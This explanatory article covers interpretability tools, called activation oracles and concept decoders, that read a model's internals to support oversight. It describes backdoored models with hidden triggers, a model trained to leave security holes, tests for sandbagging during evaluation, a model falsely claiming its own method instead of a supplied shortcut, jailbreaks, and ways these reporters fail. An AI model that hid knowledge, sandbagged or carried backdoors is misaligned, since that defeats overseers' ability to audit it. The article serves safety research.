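An overseer who can't calculate what a network will do may still be able to train a helper model to read the network's internal numbers and answer questions about them in ordinary language. For example, the engineer with the login code could record the subject model's activations while it was writing the code, then ask the helper whether the code lets anyone in without a password. The helper would be a reporter, like the one that answers questions about the diamond in the vault. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, which raises interest in this kind of internal evidence.

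A linear probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another language model wrote the training material, which consisted of prompts that gave the model being studied a goal or personality, and questions and answers about them. One challenge the survey lists is how far the trained model can apply what it learned from this material to other cases.

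### Training an activation oracle

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reporters on a wider mix of questions. Their "oracle" is an ordinary trained model whose answers can be wrong. The method has five steps.

1. Make a copy of the subject model, which will become the oracle, and attach a small set of extra weights to it. Training changes only these.
2. Run the subject model on a text and record its activations. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. The researchers take the lists for one or more tokens from a layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network.
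3. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded list, and a question. For three lists, it might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
4. Run the oracle on the prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded list to the numbers the oracle has computed for the matching placeholder.
5. Adjust the extra weights to make the known answer more likely.

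The addition in step 4 follows the formula

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v**/|**v**|

where **v** is the recorded list, **h** is the oracle's own list for the placeholder, and |**h**| is the length of **h**, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With lists of only two numbers, suppose **h** is (0, 10) and **v** is (3, 4). Their lengths are 10 and 5, so the formula doubles **v** to (6, 8) and the result is (6, 18). This scaling lets the oracle accept activations of different sizes. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's numbers instead of adding to them, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations grew too large during training.

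The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds.

| Kind of example | What the subject model reads | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (from LatentQA) | A conversation with an instruction to adopt some personality | A question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | A text such as a film review | A yes-or-no question, such as whether the review is positive |
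| Context prediction | Ordinary text | Up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones |

The third kind needs no labels because the text itself contains the answers, so developers can make as many examples as they like. Training a model with eight billion weights took ten hours on one high-end chip. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds.

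### Recovering planted secrets

Researchers usually test a reporter by planting information in a model and checking whether the reporter can recover it. Cywiński and colleagues had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 to play the word game Taboo, each giving hints about a different secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded each model's activations while it declined to reveal its word, then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the subject model followed encoded instructions that it would not disclose, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any of these altered models.

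Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. They then gave each model a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The openly available models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of the facts the models could state.

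The oracles almost always give an answer, even when they have little basis for one, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. One remedy is to ask several times and keep an answer only if most attempts agree. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time in their version of the test. When they required at least eight of ten attempts to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. An overseer might accept having fewer answers, since a missing answer does less harm than an invented one.

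Success at finding planted secrets may not carry over to behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and used the one that worked better on practice examples. An overseer who doesn't suspect a specific kind of secret could not choose questions this way. Training a model on one narrow habit can also leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the secret-word models' training data to reduce this effect, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that commercial training changes a model in many more ways at once.

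A model may also have a bad habit without representing it as bad. If it leaves security holes because it learned from careless code, its activations may contain nothing like "this is unsafe", and an honest reporter would find nothing to report. One oracle test came close to this situation. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers averaged two points out of five, which means it identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible.

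### A reporter with visible evidence

An activation oracle gives an answer without showing what it was based on. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a project of the research organisation Transluce, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the evidence visible by splitting the reporter into two parts. An encoder compares each token's activations with a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly. A decoder then receives only these concepts and a question. A person can look up automatically written descriptions of the concepts behind an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

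The encoder and decoder learn together from web text. The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 tokens, the encoder summarises the activations for the last 16, and the decoder uses that summary to predict the next 16 tokens. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether they are married. The researchers kept a training conversation only if Llama's answers to several questions fitted the assumption, so the labels depend partly on how Llama behaved.

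In one test, Llama had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim a clever method of its own. The decoder reported the hint much more often. But it did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and gave it all the activations, and a reporter built like LatentQA's did almost as well.

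The limit had mixed effects on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse. When prompts disguised a dangerous request as a dream, the decoder limited to 16 concepts recognised the danger 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. For another type of jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's score. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate answer and one with evidence they can inspect.

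### Describing a change in the weights

Activations show what a model computes on one input, so they may not reveal a habit that the input doesn't trigger. In the MIT study *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead had models describe how further training had changed their weights.

The researchers made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each trained on its own hidden topic. For example, one version mentioned basketball in its answers only if the message began with a certain three-digit code. The researchers then trained a single set of extra weights that could be attached to any version. They trained these weights on 4,660 of the versions, until each one correctly named its topic when asked, and tested them on the other 100.

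They repeated the experiment with models trained on news stories, where the task was to give the headline the stories had in common. The table shows average scores on a five-point scale for one small model, Qwen3-4B.

| | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weights trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Extra weights trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
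| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The extra weights found hidden topics without the code, and still scored 4.66 with an invisible character in place of the code. But weights trained on one kind of change were almost useless for the other. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would need a reporter that handles many kinds. Goel and colleagues hope that more varied training will produce one.

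The method also recovered none of the 100 secret codes in any of the five models tested, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suspect that working backwards from a trigger detector to the trigger is harder than revealing the behaviour. For the login code, a reporter like this might reveal that someone had trained the model to leave security holes, but not which requests would make it do so.

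### Reading or guessing?

A reporter model can answer correctly without learning anything about the subject model's reasoning. The subject model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it has just processed, so the reporter may infer the text's rough content and answer from its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual questions like those used in earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. A reporter trained with LatentQA's method averaged 64% on six sets of questions. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text and no activations. With a different model, the reporter scored 61%, compared with 68% when the model was given only the text. These questions therefore can't be used to tell whether a reporter is reading the subject model's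 knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained subject models on facts about invented people that the reporter had never seen. The reporter named the right country 72% of the time when each person's nationality was typical for their name, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue. Its answers then matched the original, typical facts better than the shuffled facts the subject model had learned. When the people's attributes were invented too, the reporter scored zero on every question.

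In another version, the reporter had learned the fictitious facts but the subject model hadn't. A faithful reporter would never have given the fictitious answers, but this one gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles got their 14% on a similar test with shuffled facts, so more varied training seems to get some information out of the subject model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed independent attempt to reproduce LatentQA, the original method, from its published code and trained model. The paper draws no conclusion from this, because a broken version of a competing method would have made its own method look better.

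A reporter that guesses from context may in effect be a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe. Training it only on examples that people can label correctly does not favor reading the activations over guessing.

### Newer reporters

Bauer and colleagues tried to create questions that an oracle couldn't answer from the text alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from what the subject model was computing at that point.

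Replacing the LatentQA examples with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where guessing would score about zero. Three further changes, including using activations from more layers, raised it to 0.44. The answers also became less vague. Bauer and colleagues still call the improvement in ability marginal, and report that the oracles often invent things. They add that an overseer could often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. The oracles may be more useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

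*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, presents a way to train two models together without labelled answers. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. According to the paper's abstract, as read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), AI agents with this tool did better than other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

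Some proposals in ARC's contest rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI. This approach is similar, and ARC's objection about hidden messages applies here too. The published descriptions seem plausible, but a human simulator would also give plausible descriptions.

### Transluce's plan for a larger system

Transluce has already trained concept decoders, which people can try online. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) proposes a much more ambitious assistant that would answer almost any well-defined question about a subject model. The assistant would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the subject model, then practise harder tasks whose results a program can verify, and finally learn to take questions in ordinary language.

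The assistant would turn a question into a testable criterion, produce data that meets the criterion, and do both in a way that people have good reason to trust. Steinhardt's example question is whether a model deliberately does badly when it believes someone is testing it. The assistant would write a short program for this.

1. Another model writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
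2. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label that marks it as a safety evaluation and once without.
3. A judge model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

The assistant then looks for descriptions of tasks that make the program output "yes". A person can check the descriptions by running the program on those tasks, without trusting the assistant.

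During training, the assistant would see many such programs with some results hidden, and have to predict those results. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong", because running the program gives the true result. This is the most direct reply to the worry about human simulators. Experiments sometimes surprise people, and a reporter that always gave the expected answer would lose reward each time that happened.

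But a program can correctly measure something other than what the overseer wanted to know. A model that suspects a test even without the label would do equally badly with and without it, so the program would find no difference. A search through many descriptions will also find some differences by chance. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the label has no effect. The difference between two averages of 20 independent ratings then has a standard error of about 0.63, so it will exceed 1.5 a little less than 1% of the time. An assistant that tried 1,000 descriptions would find about nine false examples. To remove them, someone would have to rerun the program with new tasks.

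Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that programs like this can express any well-defined oversight question, but some questions have no obvious program. For example, if a robber has fooled every sensor in the vault, no experiment on the predictor will give the developers a correct label for whether the diamond is still there.

### Testing a report by experiment

An overseer can also test a reporter by having it predict what the subject model will do next, then watching what the model does. A correct prediction is good evidence that the reporter is reading the model's internal state only if the reporter does better than someone who has read the same text. Bauer and colleagues made this comparison by asking the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle's answers were poor, averaging 2.1 out of 5, but still better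 than those of a model that read the full text. With only the last token's activations, the oracle averaged 1.26. Predictions also can't confirm a report about behaviour too rare to appear in any test.

Experimenters can also change the activations. Huang and colleagues gave Llama the message "Hi." and added a pattern for one of 58 concepts, such as denim or oceans, to its activations. They then asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The message contained no clue, so the decoder couldn't guess from context. The decoder named a relevant concept much more often than Llama itself did, and more often than a reporter built like LatentQA's. However, a pattern that researchers add may be easier to recognise than a concept that arises in ordinary use.

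The best evidence comes from changing something inside the subject model and seeing its behaviour change. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, so the decoder had probably identified part of the cause.

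No such experiment supports the decoder's most surprising output. When Llama refuses a dangerous request, its response usually expresses concern for the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many harmless conversations too. They acknowledge that it is difficult to design an experiment that directly shows why a model refused.
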